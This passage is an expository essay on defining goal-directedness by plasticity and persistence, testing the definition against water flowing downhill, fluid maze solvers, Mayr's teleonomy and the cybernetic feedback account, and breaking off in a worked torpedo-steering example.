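# Persistence toward an end state as a definition of goal-directedness, and the objection from water running downhill

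## What the definition says and where it came from

A system is goal-directed, or purposive, when it behaves for the sake of an end. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and engineers apply the term to people, falcons, kidneys, and machines such as thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), is explanation by ends, and also the study of ends. One long-running proposal defines a goal-directed system by its behaviour alone, as one that keeps reaching the same end state from different starting points, by different routes and despite disturbances.

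The definition fits a hunting falcon, which finds its way to its prey from wherever it starts and turns when the prey turns. It also fits a stream, which reaches the sea from almost any hillside and flows around the rocks in its way, though hardly anyone believes that water has a purpose. The American psychologist Albert Weiss accepted the comparison, writing in 1925 of a raindrop whose "purpose" is to get to the ocean. Clark Hull (1937) quoted the passage in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* as the best statement of the view that purposive behaviour is entirely physical.

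### Why anyone wanted an outward mark

Explaining an action by its end seems to put the cause after the effect. A student crosses the campus to reach the lecture hall, but if her arrival explains the walk, a later event appears to bring about an earlier one. Psychologists faced this difficulty early in the twentieth century with the "law of effect", the principle that a satisfying result makes the act that led to it more likely to be repeated. William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, recalled that his colleagues wanted to get rid of the law because it suggested "an effect that somehow causes its cause".

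In *Teleology*, the philosopher Matthew Tugby thinks this worry about backward causation rests on a misunderstanding. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future cutting to act as a cause. So the statement that the knife has this function must be at least partly about what the knife is like now. This reply removes the need for backward causes, but it leaves open what the present fact about the knife is.

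One old answer is that the system contains an agency that foresees the end and steers toward it. In humans, this agency is an ordinary thought or desire. For frogs and plants, vitalists (who held that physics and chemistry cannot account for life) supposed a non-physical directing power. Hull described the same habit in psychology, where people credited adaptive behaviour to a special substance called "mind" without stating its principles of operation. He also criticised the physical side of the debate, because neither Weiss nor the physicist Arthur Eddington, who doubted that one could get from electrons to moral conduct, had deduced any observable behaviour from stated assumptions.

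Observable criteria offered a way to avoid both difficulties. An observer can record where a system started, what obstructed it and where it finished without appealing to the future or to a soul.

### From Romeo to the rat

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James needed a criterion for deciding which bodily movements belonged in a book on the mind. He began with iron filings, which fly to a nearby magnet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never pass around its edge. Romeo also moves in a straight line toward Juliet while the way is clear, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way around. James concluded that the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the end depends on accidents, whereas the lover's end is fixed and his path can change without limit.

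He made the same point with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles that rise through a pail of water into an inverted, water-filled jar stay lodged under the jar's bottom. A frog in their place swims up, meets the glass, explores, goes back down and comes out under the rim. He concluded, "Again the fixed end, the varying means!"

Physiologists of James's day had already applied this test to headless frogs. When acid is put on such a frog's right knee, it wipes the acid away with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often use its left foot instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes reasoned that a trigger mechanism could not do this, since a shotgun does not fire its left barrel because the right one is empty. They concluded that the frog moved in order to remove the acid. James reported the argument but declined to judge it. He cited it to show that everybody already used action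 for an end, with a choice of means, as the test of mind.

James took this behaviour as evidence that an intelligent agent has an idea of the end before the end exists, and that this idea helps determine what the agent does. He held that the end of an inorganic process, by contrast, is a passive result of earlier causes. Later definitions left out the idea of the end and equated having a goal with the behaviour itself. A single clear exception would make such a definition false, even though the behaviour could still be a useful sign of purpose if it occasionally misled.

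James's contrast also depends on the obstacle he chose. A rising bubble slides around a pebble, and James remarked that a slight deflection at the start would have let his bubbles escape the jar. Both the bubble and the frog can get past some obstacles, but the frog can get past many more. Anyone who uses the criterion therefore has to state which obstacles count and expect goal-directedness to come in degrees.

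McDougall's "hormic" psychology went beyond offering a criterion and treated striving toward a goal as a basic kind of process that no mechanical account could replace. Writing after 1925, he listed the most essential facts about striving: the organism's energy goes into channels that bring it nearer its goal, guided by an awareness, however vague, of the situation and the goal; the activity tends to continue until the organism attains the goal, and then stops; and progress is pleasant while failure is painful. An onlooker can check the approach, the continuing and the stopping, but not the awareness or the pleasure. McDougall kept these in his account because he thought that striving always involved them. He also observed that all members of a species seek the same few kinds of goal, though how they seek them may vary a great deal.

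Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, kept the outward part of this account. Benbow Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, credits him as the first to recognise that the concepts of purpose and knowledge must be open to experiment if we are to understand animal behaviour. Tolman's rats learned a route from a start box to a goal box, and found new routes when he blocked it. According to a reviewer of the time, his *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) defined purpose by persistence and "docility", meaning teachability. Even *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, could meet this definition in an experiment.

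Tolman's article *Instinct and Purpose* (1920) anticipated the docility requirement. It argued that a slot machine is an inadequate model of a human being, partly because its responses do not change through learning. This strict requirement would also exclude an ordinary thermostat, which does not learn. Philosophers who later wanted a single account for animals and machines kept persistence and left learning out.

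McDougall had quoted the British biologist E. S. Russell as saying that a "persistence of striving" separates a living thing from everything inorganic. In 1945 Russell named three hallmarks of directed activity: active persistence toward a goal, "the use of alternative means towards the same end", and success in the face of difficulties. By McDougall's account, Russell belonged to a school that denied that mechanism could ever explain life. Within a decade of Russell's list, philosophers were using much the same one for the opposite purpose, to show that talk of goals needs nothing beyond mechanism.

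### Plasticity and persistence

The modern definition uses two terms, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines without using the word "goal". A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if and only if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensatory changes that keep it on a causal path toward the outcome. A *disturbance* is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes. The falcon is plastic because it heads for the prey from any part of the field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves or a tree is in the way. Both terms also apply to systems that hold a state instead of seeking a target, such as a human body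 that stays at 37°C in many climates and through sudden changes of temperature.

Jong Gwan Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the everyday example of a student walking to a lecture hall. She shows plasticity because she heads there whether she starts from the dining hall or her dormitory. She shows persistence because she continues walking there after stopping to greet a friend.

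A little mathematics makes the two ideas exact. Let *X* be the **state space**, the set of all states that the system can be in, together with as much of its surroundings as matters. For the falcon a state gives the positions and speeds of bird and prey. For a house with a thermostat, as Lee and McShea point out, the space can consist of temperatures. A rule of change fixes where each state leads: write φ*ₜ*(*x*) for the state that the system reaches after time *t* if it starts at *x* and nothing interferes. Now choose a set *G* of end states, small in comparison with *X*. The **basin of attraction** of *G* is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in *G*:

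*B* = { *x* in *X* : from some time onward, φ*ₜ*(*x*) stays in *G* }

Plasticity then means that *B* extends well beyond *G*. A book on a table has end states of a sort, but it stays wherever someone puts it and does not come back.

For persistence, let *D* be a set of tolerated disturbances, each of which instantly shifts the system to another state. The system is persistent on its way from *x* if *d*(φ*ₜ*(*x*)) still lies in *B* for every *d* in *D* and every time *t*. Suppose a house in winter has its thermostat set to 20°C and a boiler that cuts out for good below 5°C, so the basin runs from 5°C upward. The house starts at 12°C, and an open door can lower its temperature by up to 5 degrees. One open door leaves it at 7°C or more, and it still warms up to 20°C. Two in quick succession can take it down to 2°C, where it stays cold. A claim of persistence must therefore specify the kind,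 size and frequency of the disturbances.

Put this way, persistence is hardly a separate property. A disturbance that only shifts the state gives the system a new starting point, and whether the system recovers depends on whether that point lies in the basin. Lee and McShea likewise say that one could understand persistence simply as a tendency to move toward the goal from any arbitrary point. The two properties differ when a disturbance lasts. James's card changes where the filings would end up from every place on the table, rather than moving them to a new place. The wall between Romeo and Juliet has the same kind of effect.

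The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite gave a version in 1953 that suits such lasting changes. He belonged to the behavioural side of the discussion, which looked for the mark of a goal in what a system does and not in how its parts work. As Lee and McShea summarise him, what distinguishes goal-directed behaviour is plasticity, in the sense of movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. In the notation above, one holds the starting state *x* fixed, lets the circumstances *c* vary, and collects all those in which the system still arrives:

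*V*(*x*) = { *c* : under circumstances *c*, the path from *x* ends in *G* }

If *V*(*x*) has a single member, the system could reach the end state only in those exact circumstances, and did so by luck. The wider the range, the greater the plasticity. The filings' range includes clear tables but not cards, while Romeo's includes open ground, walls and much else. One range is clearly wider than another if it contains the other. But if one system copes with cold but not wind, and another with wind but not cold, somebody has to decide how to weigh the two.

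We can add a third property, *resourcefulness*, to plasticity and persistence. A resourceful system has several means to the same end and can switch when one fails. A compass needle has the first two properties but lacks this one. It swings back to north from any angle, so it has a wide basin and recovers from every push. But it has only one way to get there, and if a finger blocks that way, the needle presses against the finger just as the filings press against the card. The headless frog that changes feet has a second way. Tugby's definition of plasticity requires different starting positions or alternative causal paths, so a system can satisfy it with the first alone. Resourcefulness requires the second, and it is what Russell meant by alternative means and what impressed James in Romeo.

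The formulas also omit part of Tugby's definition, which requires that the system *make compensatory changes*. They describe only where paths lead, so they cannot settle whether the needle compensates for the push or the earth's magnetic field merely pulls it back. Settling that would require dividing the system into a part that is disturbed and a part that responds, and working out what would happen if the second part did nothing. Several theorists took this route and added conditions on the mechanism, such as negative feedback (control by the difference between the present state and the goal) or, for the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, a certain relation among the system's parts.

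### What a definition has to do

Tugby sums up the basic theory by saying that a system is goal-directed if and only if it behaves plastically and persistently with respect to some outcome. "If and only if" means that plasticity and persistence are *necessary* for goal-directedness, so nothing that lacks either one has a goal, and that together they are *sufficient*, so anything that has both has a goal. A condition can be necessary without being sufficient. A square must have four sides, for example, but so does a long rectangle.

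Something that has a goal but lacks plasticity or persistence would show that the two properties are not both necessary, and a pursuit that never succeeds looks like such a case. The stream appears to have both properties but no goal, which challenges the claim that they are sufficient. Lee and McShea report that "overbreadth", or admitting too many systems, is a recurring criticism, and they add that philosophers have not agreed on any set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

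Discussing one repair of the theory, Tugby says it is difficult to find a formulation that is "counterexample-free, non-circular, and non-trivial". Those three requirements are a fair standard for every version of the theory.

The first means that a definition must classify the clear cases correctly. In his book, Tugby sets a similar requirement for theories of function, but asks only that a theory roughly preserve ordinary usage. This leeway is sensible, since a good definition may decide doubtful cases and even overturn a few confident judgements. But it also means that a counterexample is only as strong as people's agreement about it, and people agree less than one might expect. Tugby, for example, writes on the first page of his book that the water and rock cycles "might well be goal-directed systems".

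A definition must also avoid using the idea of a goal to say what a goal is. Russell's hallmarks fail this requirement as worded, because they contain the words "goal", "end" and "means". Tugby's versions replace these with "outcome" and otherwise use only causal terms. A definition can also be circular in less obvious ways, by using words such as "tries" or "obstacle", or by appealing to what a machine's designer intended, since an intention is itself directed at an end. Circularity would not have troubled McDougall, who took striving to be basic, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain striving in simpler terms.

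Lastly, the definition must not apply to everything, and the formal version easily could, because it leaves the choice of both *G* and *D* open. Any process that settles down has an end state with a basin if we call the place where it settles *G*. A dropped spoon, for example, reaches the floor from any height. And if we may choose the disturbances *D* afterwards, we can pick exactly those that the system survived, so every system that survived any disturbance counts as persistent. Some rule has to fix the end states and the disturbances in advance. The obvious rule is to count only the states that the system is trying to reach and only the disturbances that hinder its attempt, but that makes the definition circular again.

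## Water running downhill, a natural process that meets the criteria

To apply the definition fairly to a stream, we have to specify the end state and the disturbances beforehand. Here the end state is the sea, and the disturbances are ordinary features of a hillside, such as boulders, hollows and banks of earth.

### How water gets down a hillside

On bare sloping ground, gravity pulls each bit of water straight down and the ground pushes back at right angles to its surface. The net force points down the steepest slope, so the water moves that way. The shape of the ground further on does not yet affect its motion. Where the water is deeper, pressure also matters. Pressure rises with depth, so water under a higher part of the surface pushes sideways toward a lower part.

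When a stream meets a boulder, the water slows against the upstream face and piles up by a few centimetres. The surface is then higher in front of the boulder than beside it, and the difference in pressure pushes the water out to both sides. The two streams flow past the boulder and rejoin downstream.

A hollow has no downhill way out, so water collects in it and the level rises. The surface stays flat because any bump would push water outward. Since the water is at the same height on every side, it flows out at the lowest point of the rim as soon as it rises that far.

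Suppose the floor of a hollow is 6 m above sea level, its west rim is at 9 m and its east rim at 8 m, and the ground beyond both rims slopes down to the same sea. Water fills the hollow to 8 m and spills east over the lower rim. If someone raises the east rim to 8.5 m, the water rises another half metre and still spills east. If they raise it to 10 m, the water rises to 9 m and spills west, because the west rim is now lower.

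The water does take longer to get over higher banks. If the hollow has upright sides and a flat floor of 100 square metres, and the stream brings in 10 cubic metres an hour, the water rises 10 centimetres an hour, so each extra metre of bank delays it by 10 hours.

| East rim | Water leaves at | Direction | Depth when it spills | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 8 m | east | 2 m | 20 hours |
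| 8.5 m | 8.5 m | east | 2.5 m | 25 hours |
| 10 m | 9 m | west | 3 m | 30 hours |

This behaviour is plastic, because rain that lands anywhere in the catchment (the area that drains to one outlet) ends up in the sea. The catchment is almost literally a basin of attraction. The behaviour is also persistent, because a bucketful carried back up the hill runs down again. The stream gets past lasting obstacles too, whereas a card was enough to stop James's iron filings. When the builders close the eastern exit, the water leaves by the western one, so it even has the resourcefulness that a compass needle lacks.

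Tugby's definition of persistence also requires compensatory changes, and the rising water level looks like one. The raised rim causes the water to rise, which cancels the rim's effect. If the level had stayed at 8 m behind a 10 m bank, the water would never have left. The hollow has no separate part that compensates, since the water that the bank holds back is the same water that rises. A philosopher could require such a part, but the definition currently does not.

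The definition requires persistence only within a certain range, so the stream's limits don't disqualify it, just as a falcon's don't. If the ground soaks up 10 cubic metres an hour, for example, the hollow never fills and the water never reaches the sea.

### Fluids in mazes

Tolman looked for purpose in rats by putting them in mazes, and fluids can also get through mazes. The chemists Fuerstman, Deschatelets and colleagues moulded mazes of channels about a tenth of a millimetre wide in silicone rubber for *Solving Mazes Using Microfluidic Networks* (2003). They filled each maze with one liquid, then pumped a dyed liquid in at the entrance. In a maze with a single through route, the dye followed that route to the exit in 5 to 30 seconds and went only a short way into the dead ends.

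The dye stays out of the dead ends because liquids hardly compress. A dead end is already full and has only one opening, so nothing can enter unless something leaves the same way. The pressure is the same from its mouth to its closed tip, so the liquid in it doesn't flow. Along a through route, the pressure falls from the entrance to the exit, and the liquid keeps moving. In *Physical maze solvers*, a review of such devices, the computer scientist Andrew Adamatzky (2016) suggests imagining a maze full of hard balls. If you push at the entrance, the balls in the dead ends have nowhere to go, but those near the exit fall out and make room for the ones behind.

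In an open maze that starts out dry, the dead ends have to fill first. Water runs into each one until the level inside matches the level at its mouth. The water there then lies still, while water on the through route keeps flowing because it keeps leaving at the exit. The maze doesn't have to be tiny. In *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (2017), Adamatzky describes one that Masakazu Matsumoto built from Lego bricks, using two litres of water and half a litre of milk. The water spread through the whole maze, and the milk then marked the shortest path.

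When there are several through routes, liquid flows along all of them at once, and fastest along the one with the least resistance. For a channel of length *L*, the time that the liquid takes to cross it is

*t* = 8*ηL*² / (*R*²Δ*P*)

where *η* is the liquid's viscosity (its thickness, in the sense in which honey is thicker than water), *R* measures how wide the channel is, and Δ*P* is the difference in pressure between the two ends. Because the time grows with the square of the length, small differences in length matter. Fuerstman and colleagues built a maze with two routes, one of 84.5 mm and one of 86.5 mm. If the channels are otherwise identical, the formula gives (86.5/84.5)² ≈ 1.048, so the longer trip should take 4.8% more time.

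The actual gap was larger, because the maze already held a liquid about five times as viscous as the ink. As the thin ink replaces the thick liquid, the resistance of a channel drops, and it drops soonest in the channel where the ink is already ahead. By the time the ink had filled the shorter route, it had covered only about 77 mm of the longer one.

They got a different result with a maze full of air. By the time the liquid came out of the shortest route, it had travelled just as far along a longer one. Air offers almost no resistance, so the length of channel still ahead made no difference to the liquid's speed. In a maze already full of liquid, by contrast, the whole route to the exit affects how fast liquid moves at the entrance. A dry hillside is like the air-filled maze, because the channel ahead has almost no effect on how fast the water moves.

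Adamatzky speculates that all twelve types of physical maze solver in his review, including fluids, electric currents and living cells, carry out a procedure that Lee published in 1961. The procedure starts at the destination and labels every neighbouring site 1, then labels their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until every reachable site has a number. Starting at the entrance and always stepping to the neighbour with the lowest number then gives the shortest path. In a fluid maze, pressure takes the place of the numbers. Adamatzky does not conclude that the fluid is solving a problem. In his later chapter he writes that "Nature does not compute" and that computation exists only in our minds. That may well be right, but it does not help the definition of goal-directedness, which is stated only in terms of outcomes and the routes to them.

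### The objection as an argument

The case against the definition can now take the form of a short argument:

1. If plasticity and persistence are sufficient for goal-directedness, then anything that reaches an outcome plastically and persistently has that outcome as a goal.
2. Running water reaches the sea plastically and persistently.
3. Running water does not have the goal of reaching the sea.
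4. Therefore plasticity and persistence are not sufficient for goal-directedness.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the definition has to reject one of them. Most defenders have tried to make the second premise false by tightening the definition so that water no longer satisfies it.

A few people have rejected the third premise instead. Weiss did so for the raindrop, and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close for falling bodies in general. Menno Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology: A Peircean Critique of Ernst Mayr's Theory*, quotes Peirce's account of a tendency to an end: if something blocks one line of mechanical causes, an independent line will bring about the result, within limits. The hollow with two rims fits this description. Peirce also wrote that the law of gravity "might without falsity be conceived as a final cause", meaning a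 cause that works as an end. He offered the word "finious" for irreversible processes that approach a final state, in case "teleological" seemed too strong. On Hulswit's reading, Peirce thought that all processes are teleological, but mechanical ones only to a negligible degree. This position is consistent, but it still needs an explanation of why a falcon is so much more teleological than a stream.

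The third premise rests on ordinary judgement, which is open to question. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Samir Okasha (2022) points out that the main participants in the twentieth-century debate took for granted that they knew which things have goals, apart from a few problem cases. He suggests that their list may reflect a human habit of projecting purposes onto nature, since psychologists have found that people see intention where there is none from a young age. But this habit would lead people to attribute too many goals, including one to the stream, and many peoples have in fact believed in river gods. Few people who know how a hollow fills still think the explanation needs a god, so the judgement that water has no goal looks safer than most of the others on the list.

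The argument concerns only whether plasticity and persistence are sufficient for having a goal. Both may still be necessary, since a counterexample would have to be something that has a goal without them, and running water has both. The argument also does not rule out a better behavioural definition, if falcons do something else that streams do not.

### Climbing now to get lower later

A stream never climbs a small rise to reach a long drop behind it. Suppose a stream 100 m above sea level reaches a point where the ground on the left slopes down into a closed basin, with its floor at 60 m and the lowest point of its rim at 95 m. On the right, a bank 20 cm high separates the stream from a channel that leads to the sea. The water could descend 100 m if it first rose 20 cm, but it runs left into the basin because the ground slopes that way.

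If enough water arrives, the basin will fill and spill over at 95 m. But in dry country, evaporation can keep pace with the inflow and prevent the basin from ever filling. This is why the rivers that run into Utah's Great Salt Lake end there, nearly 1,300 m above sea level.

Water sometimes moves upward. In the hollow in the earlier example, water from the floor at 6 m may eventually leave over the rim at 9 m, but only because more water from higher up the hill displaces it. If the stream dries up, the pool stays where it is. A fast stream can also flow up over a bump with the speed it gained on the way down.

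Liquid in a network of channels can also follow routes that reduce the total flow. *Braess's paradox and programmable behaviour in microfluidic networks* (2020) describes a network in which liquid runs through a linking channel whenever it is open, even though closing it increases the total flow from the inlets to the outlets. Closing a shortcut can sometimes speed up a city's traffic in the same way.

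Pressure explains the siphon, which looks like an exception because its water climbs a wall, seemingly in order to get lower. A tube runs from a tank, up over the wall and down to an outlet on the other side. In this example, the tank's surface is at 2 m, the top of the tube at 2.5 m and the outlet at 0.5 m. The tube is full of water, and a thumb over the outlet holds the water still. The pressure against the thumb exceeds air pressure by that of a 1.5 m column of water, the height difference between the tank's surface and the outlet. When the thumb comes off, this extra pressure drives the water out, at up to 5.4 m per second if friction is negligible. As the water leaves, the pressure at the top of the tube drops, and the air pressing on the tank's surface pushes more water up to replace it.

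Every part of the water in the tube moves because the push behind it is greater than the resistance in front. The drop on the far side affects the flow only because the tube is already full, much as a maze's exit affects the flow at its entrance only when liquid fills the path between them. If the tube contains air at ordinary pressure, water rises inside it to 2 m, level with the water in the tank, and stops half a metre short of the top. For water to flow over the bend, somebody has to fill the tube first, or the water in the tank has to rise above the bend. Some natural springs start in the second way, flowing in bursts when an underground chamber fills past the top of a bent outlet.

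### Animals that turn away from what they want

Some animals can turn away from a goal in order to reach it, which a stream cannot do. The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described tests of this ability in *The Mentality of Apes* (1917). He put a girl of fifteen months, who had been walking for only a few weeks, into a blind alley with an attractive object on the far side of the closed end. She first pushed straight toward it, then looked around, laughed, and trotted out of the alley and around to the object. A dog ran around a fence without hesitation when the food lay some way beyond it, but when the food lay right against the fence, she stood there and pushed her nose at the wire. Hens mostly ran back and forth in front of the barrier and got past it when their running happened to bring them to the open side. Köhler's descriptions of individual performances show that a child or a dog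 can make a detour, but they give little evidence of how often.

Even a successful detour may be simpler to explain than it seems. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, takes long ways around obstacles. It appears to scan the terrain before setting out, and it has to lose sight of its prey on the way. Okasha, citing the psychologist Louise Barrett, reports that experiments found no planning behind this. At each moment the spider follows a rule of thumb based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this brings it to the prey by the most direct route. If that is right, the spider doesn't need an idea of the whole route, and neither does the stream.

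It also matters whether the detour leads away from the exit or away from lower pressure. Dyed liquid in a maze often gets farther from the exit in a straight line, because the channel turns that way, but it moves toward lower pressure throughout. *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (2016) reports an experiment with droplets that propel themselves toward higher concentrations of a surfactant, a soap-like chemical. The experimenters released the chemical at the exit of a maze, and after an hour it had spread to the entrance. Its concentration depended on the distance to the exit along the channels, so it rose along the shortest path and fell in the side branches. The droplets mostly kept to the shortest path, and they made most of their wrong turns in the first twenty minutes, before the chemical had spread far enough.

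A droplet that backs away from the exit to get around a wall is following a concentration gradient at every step, even though its detour looks as clever as that of Köhler's girl. A detour therefore distinguishes purposive behaviour from flow only if the system moves against whatever guides it locally, which is height for a stream and concentration for the droplet. An observer who records only starting points, obstacles and arrivals cannot tell what guides a system, because that requires knowing something about how it works inside.

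A detour test also excludes too much to be a necessary condition. An ordinary thermostat never lets a room cool down so that it can warm the room better afterwards. A heat-seeking missile that only steers toward the heat will fly into a hill that stands between it and its target. Insects that fly toward light are a standard case of instinct, and Okasha notes that the older theorists would have called them goal-directed. Köhler's dog wanted the food as much when it lay against the fence as when it lay further off, but she made the detour only when the food was further off.

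Adamatzky's experiments suggest that success in a maze is a poor sign of having a goal, because coffee and milk did much better than leeches and plant roots. The coffee and milk traced the path through a labyrinth, and a slime mould grew through a maze to an oat flake. When he put young medicinal leeches into a water-filled maze with a warm soldering iron at its centre, they escaped from the maze altogether in half of the trials. Lettuce roots, with only gravity and the walls to guide them, often got stuck halfway and rarely reached the exit.

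### Teleomatic and teleonomic processes

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr separated streams from falcons by what controls the process. His article *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974) introduced the word *teleomatic* for processes that reach an end state through natural laws alone. Mayr, as quoted by Hulswit, says these processes are end-directed only "in a passive, automatic way". They stop when their potential is used up, as when a hot piece of iron cools, or when they meet an external obstacle, as when a falling stone hits the ground. A stream is teleomatic by this account, because it runs downhill under gravity and stops at the sea.

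Mayr contrasted these with *teleonomic* processes, which reach their end because a built-in program guides them there. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh usually gets credit for the word, which he used in 1958 for end-directed systems, although the philosopher Boris Hennig found a very similar use from about twenty years before that. Mayr's examples, as Okasha lists them, include a salmon's return to its native stream and a bacterium's movement toward oxygen. By "program" he chiefly meant instructions in DNA that natural selection assembled. He distinguished "closed" programs, which are fixed, from "open" ones, which experience can modify.

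The proposal removes the worry about backward causes, because the program exists before the process begins. It also makes the difference between the salmon and the stream internal to the salmon, so an observer of outward behaviour could miss it. The weak point is the word "program", which Mayr defined as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a given end.

Hulswit objects that without the phrase about coded information, whose meaning he finds far from obvious, the definition fits a law of nature equally well, since gravity also controls a process and leads it toward a given end. The objection is less decisive than it sounds, because he has removed the words meant to distinguish a program from such a law. Unlike gravity, a program can change while the laws of physics stay the same, as when a gene mutates.

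But the hollow is a problem for this reply. The shape of the ground is also prearranged and controls where the water goes, and somebody can change it with a spade without changing gravity. Nobody wants to call the rim of a hollow a program, so the reply now depends entirely on the word "coded", which Mayr's definition does not explain.

Hulswit also objects to the other signs of a teleomatic process. Being automatic does not separate teleomatic from teleonomic processes, because Mayr said that teleonomic processes are also strictly causal and mechanistic, which makes them as automatic as the fall of a stone. Running out of potential does not separate them either, because a sprinter also runs out of energy. And whether an obstacle is external depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The east rim that stops the water is external if the system is the water, but internal if the system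 is the whole hollow.

According to Okasha, Ernest Nagel objected that having a program is not enough for Mayr's proposal to count a process as goal-directed, since the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but does not seem to have a goal. Excluding everything automatic would also exclude the clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Nagel's main objection was that we cannot see programs and must therefore judge by behaviour. Okasha rejects this because how we recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it one.

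Okasha's own doubts about the genetic program come from genetics. Genes are crucial to all the processes Mayr had in mind, but the genome reacts to its surroundings, and whether a gene is active often depends on conditions outside it. Okasha concludes that the program is "at best a metaphor".

He would still keep the idea behind it. He suggests that goal-directed processes arise partly from an inner state that represents the end state, not necessarily consciously. Such a system could work by comparing this inner state with its actual state and then changing its actual state. He is unsure whether this covers every biological case, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. His suggestion does exclude the stream, because the heights of the rims and the level of the water are enough to determine where the water leaves the hollow, and nothing in the pool represents the sea.

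## The target-seeking torpedo and the feedback definition

A machine can compare its actual state with a desired one. A homing torpedo, for example, may carry a microphone on each side of its nose. If the target ship's propellers sound louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the sound is equally loud on both sides. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, used such machines to explain purpose in general. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the article grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

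### From passive objects to predicting cats

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They study behaviour through inputs (outside events that modify the object) and outputs (changes the object produces in its surroundings), and deliberately leave out the object's internal structure. They then divide behaviour four times.

They first define behaviour as *active* if the object itself is the source of its output energy. The object may have taken in that energy earlier, as long as the input does not power the output directly. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is passive too, because it only controls energy that remains outside it, in the moving air.

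"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour *purposeful* if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this is hitting the ship. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that voluntary action shows the idea is sound. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the movements follow automatically, without her commanding particular muscles to contract. This is good evidence that people have purposes, but an observer can't use it to tell which machines have them.

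The article's examples include a roulette wheel, a clock, a gun and a target-seeking torpedo. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose in its behaviour. A clock's designer had a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move toward any final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but reaching a goal isn't part of how it works, since someone can also fire it at random. The torpedo differs because its target-seeking is built in. Even if a sailor launches it in a random direction, it will turn toward a ship that comes within range. The classification therefore doesn't depend on the designer's intention, and this avoids one way a definition can become circular.

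The article divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. In the broad sense, feedback means that some of a machine's output returns as input. Positive feedback adds to the original input, as when a microphone is too near its loudspeaker and the sound builds into a howl. The article focuses on negative feedback, in which the object's distance from its goal controls what it does, and "signals from the goal" hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot. It calls only this kind of purposeful behaviour "teleological". Teleology in this sense doesn't require a cause that comes after its effect, because the error that moves the rudder comes before the turn.

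A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it ends before the snake could use sight to correct it. Yet the article also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signals from the goal are necessary at some time. These statements are compatible only if the snake's look at the frog before the strike counts as such a signal.

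Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts. A cat heads for where a running mouse will be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. They suggest that other mammals may be limited to low orders, and that this may partly separate them from humans. The scale gives some meaning to the idea that a falcon is more purposive than an amoeba, but it doesn't help with behaviour without feedback.

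### Why a river does not qualify

A river fails the condition on energy if gravity counts as an outside source, because gravity drives the water at every moment, whereas the torpedo carries its own battery or fuel. But under the article's definition, an object may store energy from a remote input, and one could describe a mountain lake this way, since the sun's heat raised the water that fills it. A grandfather clock also stores its energy in a raised weight. Strictly, the energy of a raised object belongs to the object and the earth together, so whether the river is active depends on whether we count the earth as part of the river.

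The energy condition also excludes too much. A stork that soars toward its wintering grounds is passive by this account and so cannot be behaving purposefully. The condition also rules out the float valve in a toilet tank. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses this valve as a first example of feedback control and traces the principle to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC. The float opens the valve when the water level drops and closes it when the level rises. But the pressure that fills the tank comes from the water mains, so the tank, like the soaring stork, only controls energy from outside.

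Other founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, cared less about energy. Warren McCulloch, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, called energy "immaterial" and held that information went around the circuit.

The feedback condition gives a firmer reason to exclude the river. The torpedo turns if the ship changes course. But a mountain stream would keep running down the same slope even if the coastline shifted so that the nearest sea lay to the east instead of the west, because nothing from the sea reaches the stream to correct its course.

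A toilet tank shows the difference. Its float is a separate part that responds to the water level and operates the valve. If someone holds the float up after a flush, the tank stays nearly empty, even though the water supply and the valve both work. The tank also has an overflow drain, which keeps the water from rising too far in the same way as the rim of a hollow does. The drain has no separate part that responds to the level, and water runs out when it reaches the lip.

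However, "signals from the goal" must indicate an error that the system then corrects. If any influence from the end state counted, the definition would also include a liquid-filled maze, because its exit affects the flow at its entrance.

### Correcting an error of 40 degrees

Suppose that the torpedo points 40 degrees to the right of the ship. At regular intervals it measures its heading error and turns back by *k* times that amount. If the ship's bearing stays the same, then

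new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

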